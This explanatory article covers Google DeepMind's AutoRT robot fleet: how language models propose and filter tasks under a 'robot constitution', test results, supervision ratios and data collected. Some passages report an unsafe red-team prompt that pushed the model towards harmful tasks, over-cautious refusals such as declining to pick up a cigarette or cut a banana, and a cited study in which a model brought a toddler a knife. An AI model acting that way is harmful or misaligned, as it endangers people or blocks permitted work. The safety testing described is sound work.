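# AutoRT: Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and the robot fleet directed by language models

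## What AutoRT is and why it was built

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind announced on 4 January 2024, is a system for collecting robot training data. It sends wheeled robots around ordinary workplaces, uses AI models to describe what each robot's camera sees and propose tasks, and records the robot's attempts. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) report in *AutoRT* that they ran the system for about seven months in four office buildings, among offices, kitchens and cafeterias that were in use. The robots were mobile manipulators, each with a camera and a single arm with a gripper on a self-driving base. The robots made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 differently worded tasks.

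Accounts of the fleet's size differ slightly. Ahn and colleagues count 53 robots over the whole period, with more than 20 working simultaneously at the peak. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), gives 52 in total and up to 20 at once. The number running at the same time matters more than the total because it determines how much a small group of people had to watch.

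The robots are directed by a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates text in response to a prompt, and a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input. In AutoRT, the VLM describes the scene in front of the robot and names objects in it, such as a sponge, a napkin and a snack. The LLM uses that description to generate a list of tasks, such as putting the snack on the countertop. A second LLM step removes tasks that appear unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities, following written rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. The robot then attempts one of the remaining tasks. Each recorded attempt counts as an episode whether or not the robot succeeds, so the total of 77,000 includes failures.

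Neither model moves the arm. That is the work of a policy, the field's word for whatever turns what a robot senses into movements, be it a program, a trained model or a person at the controls. AutoRT had three policies available for gathering data, its "collect policies":

- Teleoperation: a person controls the robot directly while the system records its movements.
- The scripted pick: a short program lowers the gripper to an object, closes it and lifts.
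- RT-2: a Google robot control model from 2023, built on a VLM.

RT-2's predecessor, RT-1, which Google published in 2022, was not built on a VLM. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that AutoRT works with either model. In the paper, Ahn and colleagues instead trained RT-1 further on the finished data to check whether the data were useful.

They also state the problem formally. A fleet of N robots has fewer human supervisors than robots, and the system isn't told how the rooms are laid out or what is in them. For any state s that a robot observes, the system must generate tasks t that at least one of k collect policies can carry out, and match each task to a suitable policy. In the version they ran, k was 3.

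As far as Ahn and colleagues know, AutoRT was the first system in which LLM-controlled robots drove themselves around real settings, proposed their own goals and acted on them. SayCan, an earlier Google system from 2022, used a language model to break a request into steps a robot could perform, but a person had to make the request. Voyager, from 2023, had an LLM that chose its own goals, but it worked inside the video game Minecraft, where reliability and safety are much smaller problems than in a staff kitchen.

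### The shortage of robot data

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, and image models from pictures already online. No comparable stock of robot movements exists, because few robots are out in the world doing things and recording them. In a March 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Mother of Robots Keerthana Gopalakrishnan of Google Robotics*, Gopalakrishnan, one of the AutoRT paper's two corresponding authors, said that robots can learn much of their reasoning and planning from human text, but still need a record of actions, such as where the arm went and when the gripper closed. The steps for fetching a drink, for example, are about the same for a person and a machine. Somebody has to create the action records, usually by teleoperation.

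RT-1 shows how much work this takes. Its training set held about 130,000 demonstrations covering some 700 tasks, and the project lasted a year and a half. People used virtual-reality controllers to steer the robots through each task in mock kitchens, which the team called robot classrooms. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, calculated an average of 367 demonstrations per working day.

The dataset was still small by the standards of language modelling. Gopalakrishnan estimated that a typical episode had 40 or 50 steps, with about 11 tokens per step (a token is the unit of data a language model processes or predicts). At 50 steps per episode, the whole dataset comes to roughly 70 million tokens. She called it far smaller than the datasets for language and images.

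The training data also covered few objects. Ted Xiao, then also at Google DeepMind, said in a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind*, that the 130,000 demonstrations involved only about 17 objects, among them chip bags, soda cans and water bottles. This was partly deliberate, because the team had wanted many skills on few objects. Within those limits RT-1 worked very well, and Labenz put its success rate at 97%. Gopalakrishnan expected it to cope with a Google kitchen it had never seen, because Google's kitchens resemble one another and things sit at similar heights, but she told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that she doubted it would work in a private home.

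RT-2 was an attempt to find out whether data from the internet could make up for the shortage of robot data. Its developers took a model that had already learned from images and text on the web and co-fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a mixture of its old data and new robot data so that it would learn the new material without losing too much of the old. They also wrote robot actions in the same form as language, so that one model could answer a question about a picture or output a movement.

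RT-2 could follow an instruction to move a Coke can to the sum of one plus two, even though the robot demonstrations had not taught it arithmetic. But its movements still came from Google's own recordings, and it did not produce new kinds of movement, Gopalakrishnan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024. She thought this was to be expected, since the physics of grasping different objects is mostly absent from the web. So RT-2 reduced the need for data about what things are, but robots still needed about as much data about how to handle them. Ahn and colleagues similarly predict that if web data keep improving what robots recognise, the next bottleneck will be a shortage of varied, useful motions.

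Another option was to pool the data laboratories already had. In the RT-X project, Google and a group of mostly academic laboratories combined their datasets and trained single models across many types of robot. In most cases the shared model beat the ones the laboratories had built for their own machines. But the datasets overlapped a good deal. Gopalakrishnan said much of everyone's data was of robots picking things up and putting them down, because each group had been working on that separately. If more laboratories did the same, the number of episodes would grow faster than their variety.

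Before AutoRT, robots that gathered data by themselves generally did so in constrained laboratories, on a few tasks such as grasping or pushing. Human demonstrations could be far more varied, but each one occupied a person. Gopalakrishnan pointed out in both interviews that demonstration data therefore grow only in proportion to the people and robots at work. Adding operators was harder than adding robots. In 2023, about ten months before AutoRT was announced, she said that building 50,000 robots is "just a question of money" and that the total amount of data could grow much faster if robots could collect it without an operator. One way she suggested was to have foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs and VLMs) do the collecting, with little or no extra training.

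Gopalakrishnan had other hopes too, mainly that robots could learn from video of people. She argued that nobody would teach a robot to play basketball at a professional level by teleoperating it; they would have it watch games. But she described transferring human movement to robots as an unsolved problem, and AutoRT did not depend on solving it.

### Gopalakrishnan's role and her account of the motive

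Gopalakrishnan had worked on many of the projects that led to AutoRT. She co-authored SayCan, RT-1 and RT-2, as well as the 2023 mapping method that AutoRT's robots use to find objects worth driving to. Google Research's list of her publications also includes a 2023 paper on a fleet of mobile manipulators that sorted waste in office buildings. Those robots already worked outside the laboratory, but only on one job that people had chosen in advance.

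The AutoRT paper lists its 27 authors alphabetically. Gopalakrishnan and Alex Irpan are the corresponding authors and are noted as equal contributors. They are the only two marked in all seven columns of the contributions table, which range from model training and navigation to leadership and writing. Every column also includes several other people, so the table doesn't support crediting any component to one person.

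The author note for the textbook *AI for Robotics* (Imran and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) describes Gopalakrishnan as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on robot manipulation and on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google DeepMind's page *CoRL & Humanoids 2025* lists her on the organising committee of that year's Conference on Robot Learning, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) lists her as an author. That report is part of the laboratory's work on its current line of robot models, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest version in November 2026.

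In a lecture that Labenz quoted in the 2023 interview, Gopalakrishnan placed robotics "somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3". These are OpenAI language models from 2019 and 2020, and GPT-3 was better largely because it was larger and learned from more text. The comparison implies that robotics had a method that was beginning to improve with scale but had not yet been scaled up enough. A year later she said that data had been missing, while Xiao thought the field had moved closer to the GPT-3 stage. Unlike OpenAI, which could find most of its extra text online, a roboticist who wants ten times the data has to produce it.

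Gopalakrishnan began her account of AutoRT, given to The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, with RT-1's success in familiar settings. The team decided to assume that "maybe we do have what is needed to solve robotics" and to see what robot learning would look like with far more data from far more varied places. Mock kitchens were poorly suited to this because somebody has to furnish and rearrange them. It seemed better to run the robots in real buildings, which were already varied.

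She acknowledged that this was an assumption. If existing training methods were good enough, what they lacked was varied data, and a machine for producing it was the right thing to build. Otherwise, more episodes might not help much. Data quality was also a problem. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and it is hard to collect more of them without lowering standards. Cheaper data are easier to collect in quantity, but a clumsy robot working alone fails often.

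The announcement paired AutoRT with two projects that took other approaches to robot learning. SARA-RT made models of the RT family run faster. RT-Trajectory, which Gopalakrishnan also co-authored, made existing recordings more useful by drawing the gripper's path as a line over the training videos. On 41 tasks absent from its training data, RT-Trajectory succeeded 63% of the time, against 29% for RT-2. AutoRT gathers more data, which is one of the two approaches to the data problem that Gopalakrishnan described in the interview. The other is to build policies that need less.

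The number of available people soon limits that approach. Around 20 robots ran at once in AutoRT, and Gopalakrishnan was already thinking about hundreds. A company might buy hundreds of robots, but it could not sensibly hire hundreds of teleoperators, so most of the robots would have to work without a person at the controls most of the time. The team therefore rationed human attention. They estimated how much would be available and reserved it for tasks that the robots' own policies could not do or had made mistakes on. Much of the remaining work, including choosing what to attempt in a room no one had prepared, went to LLMs and VLMs, which could already make some sense of unfamiliar scenes and reason about written rules.

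## How the system chooses a task and checks it against rules

AutoRT repeats the same sequence for every episode. The robot first drives to a promising spot. After it attempts a task, the software scores how different the episode was from earlier data and starts the sequence again. Ahn and colleagues built the sequence as a graph of small programs, some of which move the robot while others only query the LLM. After every time step, the software checks whether to switch to another program.

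### Where to go and what to propose

Each building needs a map before collection can start. A VLM turns every object the robot detects into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for things with similar meanings. The map stores each embedding with the object's position. Words have embeddings too, so a search for "sponge" finds the places on the map that best match the word. The team made one map per environment and copied it to all the robots there.

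Normally, though, nobody sends the robot to find a sponge. Ahn and colleagues took about 70 object names from earlier projects, such as "apple", "drawer" and "snack jar", and averaged their embeddings to get a single query, φ_q. They wanted to steer the robots towards places where the tasks would be fairly easy. A possible destination i, with embedding φ_i, receives this score:

score_i = (φ_i · φ_q − m) / (M − m)

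The dot product φ_i · φ_q is larger when the destination has more in common with the familiar objects. Its smallest and largest values on the map are m and M, so the best match scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

The robot picks a destination at random, with probability proportional to its score raised to the power β. With β = 1, the value the team used, a destination scoring 0.8 is twice as likely as one scoring 0.4. With β = 3, it would be eight times as likely. The team kept β low for variety and recommends a higher value for collecting a particular kind of data. The list of names included "human" and "tv", which the robots were not supposed to touch. The team never changed the list or tested the system without it, so it isn't clear how much the list helped.

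When the robot arrives, the VLM describes the camera image and names five objects in it. The LLM gets only this text, so if the VLM invents an object, or misses one because the image is blurred, the error carries over into the list of tasks.

The system also draws one of the three collect policies at random for the episode, with odds that depend mainly on how many robots each person is watching. The prompt for proposing tasks depends on which policy comes up:

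- For the scripted pick, the LLM sees only the object names and proposes three tasks of the form "pick orange".
- For RT-2, it proposes ten tasks from a few patterns, such as moving one object near another or opening something. The prompt points out that drawers open and apples don't.
- For teleoperation, it also proposes ten tasks, but the prompt rules out "boring pick and place" and asks for creative, precise movements, such as putting a key into a lock.

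Human operators do the harder tasks, which have included fluffing the pillows on a couch and arranging cups in a circle. The team did not train the LLM to choose tasks or check them against rules, and relied on the wording of the prompts.

### Filtering the proposals

The LLM does not always follow its instructions, so AutoRT prompts it a second time to check the proposed tasks. Ahn and colleagues call this step the affordance filter (an affordance is something a robot can do with what is around it). For each task, the LLM must either name a suitable collect policy or reject the task and give a reason. The prompt contains the robot constitution, a short summary of what each policy can do, and 14 example tasks with the answers the team wanted. Half of the examples are shown here.

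| Example task | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Peel the banana | Reject: needs two arms |
| Put a new jug in the water cooler | Reject: too heavy |
| Pick person | Reject: cannot harm a person |
| Pick up a shadow | Reject: not a real object |
| Put the beans into the coffee grinder | Teleoperation |
| Pick up tea bag | Scripted pick |
| Close drawer | RT-2 |

Suppose the LLM had proposed all 14 tasks for a robot whose policy for the episode was teleoperation. It would reject five, including peeling the banana, because the robot has only one arm, even with a person controlling it. Six more are possible but suit the scripted pick or RT-2. That leaves counting the candy in a drawer, watering a plant and putting beans into the coffee grinder. The system would choose one of these three at random, and the operator would attempt it.

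The filter sorts tasks among all three policies, even though the system has already sampled one. Ahn and colleagues note that it would be enough to check whether each task suits the sampled policy, but they found that sorting among all three worked well enough.

### The robot constitution

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are written in English, which used to make them useless to engineers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a roboticist's objection from 2009, "how the heck do you program that?" An LLM can take such rules in its prompt. Ahn and colleagues borrowed the idea of a constitution from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles. Anthropic used the results for training, whereas AutoRT only includes its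 rules in the prompts for proposing and filtering tasks.

The rules fall into four groups:

- Foundational rules: a robot "may not injure a human being" (F1). It must protect itself unless that conflicts with F1 (F2), and obey people unless that conflicts with F1 or F2 (F3).
- Safety rules: no tasks involving people, animals or other living things (S1), no sharp objects, such as knives (S2), and no electrical objects, such as computers (S3).
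- Embodiment rules: the robot must not lift anything heavier than a book, though it may push a plastic chair (E1). It must not attempt anything that takes two arms, such as opening a bottle (E2).
- Guidance rule: the robot should follow a human command if there is one (G1). This lets someone ask the whole fleet for gardening tasks, for example. The team normally left it blank.

The foundational rules differ from Asimov's laws in two ways. First, they omit the clause in his first law that forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. Ahn and colleagues dropped it because their robots can do little to intervene, and because they did not want to bias the system towards inaction. They don't explain the second reason further, and it is hard to follow because the clause forbids inaction.

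They also swapped the second and third laws, putting self-protection before obedience, because they reasoned that people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the other way round. In *Runaround*, the 1942 story in which the laws first appear, a robot circles a pool of fuel because it has orders to fetch some but the pool is dangerous. Under AutoRT's ordering, it would stay away.

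The published rules have some gaps. Ahn and colleagues say the safety rules discourage handling fragile objects, but none of the three mentions fragility. The filter's accepted examples include watering a plant, even though S1 excludes living things. Gopalakrishnan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that the robots could not handle liquids, and no rule covers those either. The LLM may fill some of these gaps from general knowledge, but the result then depends on how it interprets the rules.

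Gopalakrishnan gave an example of how the same words can be interpreted in several ways. As she remembered it, the system had been instructed to avoid anything harmful, and it declined to pick up a cigarette on those grounds, although smoking is what makes a cigarette harmful and picking one up would not damage the gripper. She did not think the robots were clever enough to look for ways around the rules. More often, the problem was that they could not do unfamiliar tasks at all.

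### Whether the prompts and rules worked

Ahn and colleagues first tested the proposed tasks before any filtering. They put a robot in front of five scenes and generated 75 tasks with each of three methods. The simplest was a template that joined a random verb to an object the VLM had named, much as the RT-1 team had done. The other two used AutoRT's LLM, one without guidance and one with a request such as "collect gardening tasks". They counted a task as feasible if the robot could complete it and relevant if it fit the request.

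| How tasks were generated | Feasible | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 39 of 75 (52%) | 20 of 75 (27%) |
| LLM without guidance | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| LLM with guidance | 58 of 75 (77%) | 46 of 75 (61%) |

The template produced nonsense such as "open glass" and "close electronics", so it was easy to beat on feasibility. The guidance rule had a clearer effect. With it, the LLM suggested moving a plant into better light or removing its dead leaves, instead of moving it from one side of the table to the other. Guidance may also have made the tasks slightly less feasible, but the difference is only four tasks out of 75. Ambitious requests also produce tasks the robots shouldn't attempt. One of the cleaning tasks was to unplug a cable and coil it, which the filter would have had to reject.

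The next test covered the filter under ordinary conditions. The team reviewed all 259 tasks proposed from 64 scenes and judged 228 (88%) to be safe and feasible and 31 to be unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%). Of the 214 tasks that remained after filtering, 200 (93%) were safe and feasible.

These figures also imply that the filter rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its 45 rejections were mistakes. Ahn and colleagues consider this the better kind of error, and it does little harm when the LLM can propose another task. The 14 unsuitable tasks that got through are more worrying. All of them came up when the system had selected teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot. The team attributes this to that prompt's demand for highly varied tasks. The operators refused all 14, and no unsuitable task in this sample reached the scripted pick or RT-2.

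For a harder test, the team set up five scenes containing things the robots should avoid, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They used three prompts to generate tasks:

- An unsafe prompt told the LLM that the robot's job was to disassemble an office, and gave examples such as poking someone with a pen.
- A minimal prompt was the normal teleoperation prompt without the constitution.
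- A constitutional prompt included the rules.

The researchers then applied no filter, a minimal filter without the rules, or the full constitutional filter. The table gives the share of remaining tasks that were both safe and feasible.

| Filter | Unsafe prompt | Minimal prompt | Constitutional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Minimal | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
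| Constitutional | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Adding the constitution to the first prompt raised the share of acceptable tasks from 18% to 70%, and adding it to the filter as well raised the share to 83%. The minimal filter discarded a larger share of the good tasks than of the bad ones, so it did not help.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that the constitution works best when it appears at both steps. On the project page, which omits the unsafe prompt, using it at both steps gives the highest share of good tasks, at 83%. In the full table, the unsafe prompt followed by the constitutional filter did slightly better, at 87%, but that was 13 good tasks out of 15, and one more bad task among the 15 would have lowered the figure to 80%. Using the constitution at both steps left 25 good tasks. A fleet needs enough tasks to do, so this larger number is a better reason to include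 the rules at both steps than the percentages are.

The filter was best at catching blatant cases. It rejected 34 of 36 unsuitable tasks (94%) from the unsafe prompt and 35 of 41 (85%) from the minimal one, but only 67% of those from the constitutional prompt. The paper prints this last result as 26/39, which must be an error because that prompt produced only 15 unsuitable tasks. The other numbers in the table imply 10/15, which is also 67%. The rate probably dropped because the rules in the constitutional prompt had already prevented the obvious violations, leaving the filter with less obvious ones.

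Ahn and colleagues report how the minimal and constitutional filters handled ten sample tasks from a scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher. The minimal filter rejected only one task, lifting a table. It sent cutting paper with the scissors to a teleoperator and assigned moving the extinguisher to RT-2. The constitutional filter rejected nine of the ten under the rules on weight and sharp objects. It sent the remaining task, turning the extinguisher round to read its label, to a teleoperator.

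The jump from 18% to 70% doesn't measure safety alone, because the scores count impossible tasks as failures along with dangerous ones. An LLM can't know that the robot has one arm unless the prompt includes this, which may be why the minimal prompt did no better than the prompt designed to produce bad tasks. The minimal prompt also never mentioned safety, so the test can't separate the effect of these particular rules from the effect of mentioning safety at all. The filter comparison is also flawed, because the minimal filter's examples still cited rules E1, E2 and F1 from the constitution.

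### What rules in a prompt can and cannot do

Later work by Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, two of whom had also worked on AutoRT, gives a better idea of what the rules themselves contribute. They argued that a human-written constitution like AutoRT's would miss many rare dangers, so they used AI models to generate hazardous versions of ordinary scenes and write rules to prevent the hazards. They then compared 339 constitutions by how often a model using each one matched people's judgments about which instructions were undesirable.

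With no constitution, the answers of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's 83.6% of the time. Asimov's three laws raised this to 85.1%, and a generated constitution, the best overall, raised it to 87.7%. The gaps were much larger when the prompt told the model to treat good as bad. Agreement was then 33.6% without rules, 65.1% with Asimov's laws and 80.9% with the generated constitution. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because the model without rules was asked a different question that depended more on its own judgement of good and bad. Still, the results suggest that a capable model has already learned most of the safety guidance in a short constitution, and that rules matter more when the model's own judgement is unreliable. The model still has to be given facts about the robot's body, because general knowledge can't replace them.

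More rules did not remove the problem Gopalakrishnan had described. The generated constitution with the best overall score was about 300,000 characters long, too long for most people to check. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution rejected cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It stretched a rule about breakable things to cover fruit, whereas AutoRT's example of a banana that must not be peeled is based on a plain fact about the robot.

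AutoRT also checks its tasks entirely as text, which is a weak point of safety tests more generally. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were written out, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. AutoRT's LLM had the narrower job of choosing tasks, not steering the arm, but it depended just as much on an accurate description of the room, because a rule against knives can't work if the VLM leaves the knife out.

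Google DeepMind's newer systems still use a model to check what a robot is about to do. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a benchmark that measures whether such a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. AutoRT's filter had to make much the same decisions in 2023. The newer model can also respond to events during a task. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. AutoRT's constitution had no such role because the LLM applied it before the robot moved.

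Gopalakrishnan told The Cognitive Revolution that the constitution was meant to help with the shortage of supervisors: "if no one's watching the robot, the rules could be watching the robot." She compared it to the laws that govern people on the road, and expected robots to have their own code of behaviour in the distant future. When Nathan Labenz pointed out that people still get around the long lists of rules in chatbots' prompts, she agreed that even elaborate prompting cannot guarantee safety. She said a chatbot that fails one time in ten may still be useful, but a robot that fails can break things or run its arm into someone. The robots therefore also had limits on speed and force, and a person kept them in sight while AutoRT was running.

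## How many robots one person supervised, and what the fleet collected

Someone always had to watch the robots, so the size of the fleet depended on how many one person could watch. Ahn and colleagues report that each supervisor watched three to five mobile robots at once. They also ran some stationary robots, which attempted one task after another without driving between them. These robots moved within a smaller area, so one person could watch up to eight.

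At these ratios, 20 mobile robots need four supervisors if each person watches five, or seven if each watches three. Twenty stationary robots would need three. Covering breaks and shifts would take more people. Spreading the robots across buildings can also raise the number, because nobody can see into two buildings at once. If five robots worked in each of four buildings and one person could watch only three, every building would need two people, or eight in all.

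In their acknowledgements, Ahn and colleagues thank 16 people for helping with data collection, model evaluation and supervision, and another seven for setting up and maintaining the robots. The list covers the whole project, and some of the 16 may only have evaluated models, so we can't tell from it how many people worked on a typical day.

### How the ratio affected the choice of policy

AutoRT picks the collect policy at random, so the team could adjust how often robots were teleoperated to suit the number of people available. When one person supervised three robots, the team kept the probability of teleoperation below one third.

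If N robots each choose teleoperation with probability p, then on average Np of them need an operator at the same time. One person can control only one robot at a time, so Np has to stay below 1. With five robots, p must be less than a fifth, and with eight, less than an eighth. This prevents a growing backlog, but several robots can still need the operator at once. If three robots began their episodes together with p = 0.3, there would be a 22% chance that at least two needed the operator.

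This calculation treats all episodes as equally long, but arranging cups in a circle probably takes longer than grabbing a can. If, for illustration, a demonstration took five times as long as a scripted pick, a person with five robots could demonstrate at most about one episode in 21, or roughly 5%.

These odds implement the rationing of human attention that Gopalakrishnan described to The Cognitive Revolution in 2024. Ahn and colleagues wanted to collect demonstrations at least as fast as one operator working with one robot would. Demonstrations contained the most varied movements, so they accepted that the robots working on their own might get help less often.

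### What people still did

Supervisors had more to do than control the arms:

- **Watching.** At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight, unless the team had barricaded the workspace. Google DeepMind adds that the supervisor had a physical switch to deactivate them.
- **Removing hazards.** Staff cleared away objects that a robot could not handle safely, even though the constitution already told the LLM to avoid them.
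- **Checking tasks.** Before demonstrating a task, the operator checked that it made sense. This was how operators caught the 14 unsuitable tasks that got past the affordance filter.
- **Resetting scenes.** The supervisor occasionally rearranged a scene by hand after an attempt.
- **Supplying objects.** The team gathered more than 100 assorted objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans. They scattered some of them around the buildings each day and changed the selection daily.

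The last job was necessary because the LLM proposes tasks only for what the robot sees. In an ordinary office, it would mostly have proposed tasks with office supplies. Besides offices, kitchens and lounges, the robots worked in rooms that were less natural because the team had set them up with objects on various surfaces.

In a small trial, Ahn and colleagues asked supervisors to increase the variety further. After each episode, the robot read out a score for how different the scene looked from earlier data, and the supervisor rearranged things to raise the next score. The resulting scenes had crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on chairs. The method gave supervisors quick feedback but also more work.

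Other safeguards worked without a person. A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a set threshold, and each had a driving boundary it was supposed to stay inside. Gopalakrishnan also mentioned measures to avoid collisions. These protections did not depend on the LLM interpreting a rule correctly. The driving boundary was the only part of the setup the team had to change for each building, and they could start collecting data in a new one within a day.

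In the paper's abstract, Ahn and colleagues describe deploying robots in "completely unseen scenarios with minimal human supervision". The scenarios were unseen in that nobody told the robots where the objects were or which tasks to expect. But the robots had a boundary and a map of each building, and people had removed some objects and added others. The buildings also became familiar as collection went on, even though the objects kept changing. Supervision was minimal in that there were fewer people than robots, but the robots could not be left alone.

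### What the fleet collected

The team recorded 77,289 episodes, split very unevenly among the three collect policies. Ahn and colleagues report each policy's episode count and success rate, and the other figures below follow from those.

| Collect policy | Episodes | Share of episodes | Success rate | Successes (approx.) | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pick | 73,293 | 95% | 21% | 15,400 | 86% |
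| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 4% | 82% | 2,500 | 14% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1% | 4.7% | 44 | under 1% |
| All | 77,289 | 100% | 23% | 17,900 | 100% |

The 77,000 episodes include about 59,000 failures, and almost all of the episodes were attempts to pick something up. People controlled the robot in one episode in 25, but those episodes account for about one in seven of the successes.

The scripted pick's low success rate is not surprising given how little the program does. An LLM wrote the first draft, and the team corrected it by hand because the LLM's code tended to miss unusual cases that matter when a program runs for months. The program looks up the object's position and moves the gripper towards it. At 5 cm from the target it half closes the gripper, and at 2 cm it closes it fully and aims for a point 25 cm higher. It also closes the gripper and lifts if the arm has been stuck for ten time steps.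 It turns the gripper by small random amounts rather than fitting the grip to the object's shape. The published version also doesn't check whether the gripper is holding anything before lifting.

RT-2 did much worse, even though it was the most advanced of the robots' own policies. Only about 44 of its 936 episodes succeeded. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the new surroundings, where the rooms were more complex than those in RT-2's training data, the objects were different, and the robot had to drive between scenes. They ran RT-2 less often because of its low success rate.

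The success rates of the three policies are not directly comparable because their tasks differed in difficulty. The scripted policy only had to pick things up, while RT-2 might also have to open a drawer or stand a bottle upright. Operators had the hardest tasks and still succeeded 82% of the time, so they probably outperformed the autonomous policies by more than the table shows.

Earlier projects had already recorded large numbers of picking attempts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that they concentrated on grasping because a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding an object. One project from 2018 recorded more than 800,000 grasp attempts with up to 14 robots. Another, QT-Opt, used more than 580,000 attempts to train a policy that grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. AutoRT worked in more varied places, but it recorded far fewer grasps than either project, and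 its scripted program was much less reliable than QT-Opt's trained policy.

### What the ratio gained

With one person supervising five robots, Ahn and colleagues collected only slightly more hours of teleoperated data each day than one operator per robot would produce. The increase came from spending less time on resets. An operator normally has to wait while someone puts the objects back after a demonstration, but an AutoRT robot could drive to a different scene instead.

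Meanwhile, the other robots collected data autonomously. For every demonstration, the fleet recorded about 24 episodes in which no person controlled the arm. Among successful episodes, the ratio was about six to one, and nearly all the autonomous successes were scripted picks. AutoRT therefore collected roughly 15,400 successful picks with little extra work from operators, but operator time still limited how many of the more complex movements it could collect, because only people could demonstrate them. Ahn and colleagues list this among the system's limitations, noting that a fixed amount of operator time yields fewer successful episodes if the autonomous policies can do only simple tasks or often fail in new places.

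Google Research's *RT-1* reports that 13 robots collected 130,000 demonstrations in 17 months, which works out to about 7,600 a month. AutoRT averaged about 11,000 episodes a month, but only 2,600 of those were successes and 440 were teleoperated. The comparison is rough because it doesn't account for how many people worked on each project or for how long. Still, AutoRT clearly wasn't a faster way to collect demonstrations like RT-1's.

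Teleoperation's share was also well below the limit set by the supervision ratio. Even at eight robots per person, up to an eighth of the episodes could have been demonstrations if all episodes were equally long, but only 4% were. Long demonstrations could explain much of the difference, as in the example with five robots. Operators may also have been busy with other jobs or absent for part of the time.

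A larger fleet would still need more supervisors. At AutoRT's ratios, 200 mobile robots would need 40 to 67 supervisors, far fewer than one operator per robot but still a large staff.

### Supervision in newer fleets

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports a comparable figure of six robots per person, with two people supervising twelve robots. The floor operator watches all twelve, resets the scenes and presses a key when a robot needs help. The other person sits at a virtual-reality station and takes control of whichever robot needs help. The researchers separated the jobs partly because training a skilled teleoperator can take weeks or months, and they didn't want that person walking around and tidying up.

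One person supervised six robots in HELP, compared with three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones in AutoRT. HELP's robots worked at fixed stations, so the stationary figure is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the ratio has not improved. The robots' ability to work by themselves has improved a lot. After training, the policies in HELP succeeded in 80% to 95% of trials on four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator and moving test tubes between racks. However, the team had trained the policies for these few known tasks, whereas AutoRT's robots faced thousands of instructions in rooms that changed.

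AutoRT's software decides before an episode begins whether a person will control the arm, whereas in HELP the robot begins alone and the teleoperator steps in only if it gets into trouble. A second model, trained on the floor operator's earlier decisions, can also call for help. The operator therefore spends more time on situations the robot can't handle and less on movements it can already perform.

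*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes another project that trained with a much larger fleet of up to 96 robots. The robots learned from their own successful attempts after people had finished demonstrating and correcting the tasks. Across five tasks, human corrections accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. The robots' own experience then raised it to 97.3%.

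Even in the second stage, operators had to label every attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. One task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, took two to three minutes. If 96 robots did this without waiting, they would need 32 to 48 resets a minute. The real number must have been lower because robots wait for resets, but the work still grows with the fleet. AutoRT's mobile robots could avoid some resets by driving away.

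Equipment failures also add to the operators' work. During one day of training with all 96 robots, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet about every 22 minutes. The software restarted the affected robot's control program and let the others continue, so the robots lost only 1.3% of their total working time to faults. Operators still had to repair broken hardware.

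## What the data were worth, and whether the method scales

The work was worthwhile only if robots could learn from the recordings. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced AutoRT, it argued that larger and more varied datasets would help robot learning to scale. Ahn and colleagues concentrated on variety. They thought the available training methods were too weak to show how useful such data were. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, had trouble with so many different settings, and imitation learning, in which it copies recorded movements, needed nearly perfect examples. They therefore judged AutoRT mainly by how diverse its data were and ran only a small training test.

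### How varied the data were

The team measured the variety of the instructions and of the images separately. For the instructions, a language model turned each task into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to have length 1. The score is the average distance between embeddings. If the angle between two of them is θ, their distance is:

d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

The distance between two instructions is 0 if they are identical and √2, or about 1.414, if they are unrelated and their embeddings are at right angles. Single pairs can be further apart, but the average over a large set can't exceed about 1.414, which the paper gives as the optimum.

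| Source of the tasks | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Language Table (earlier robot dataset) | 0.988 |
| BC-Z (earlier robot dataset) | 1.070 |
| RT-1 | 1.073 |
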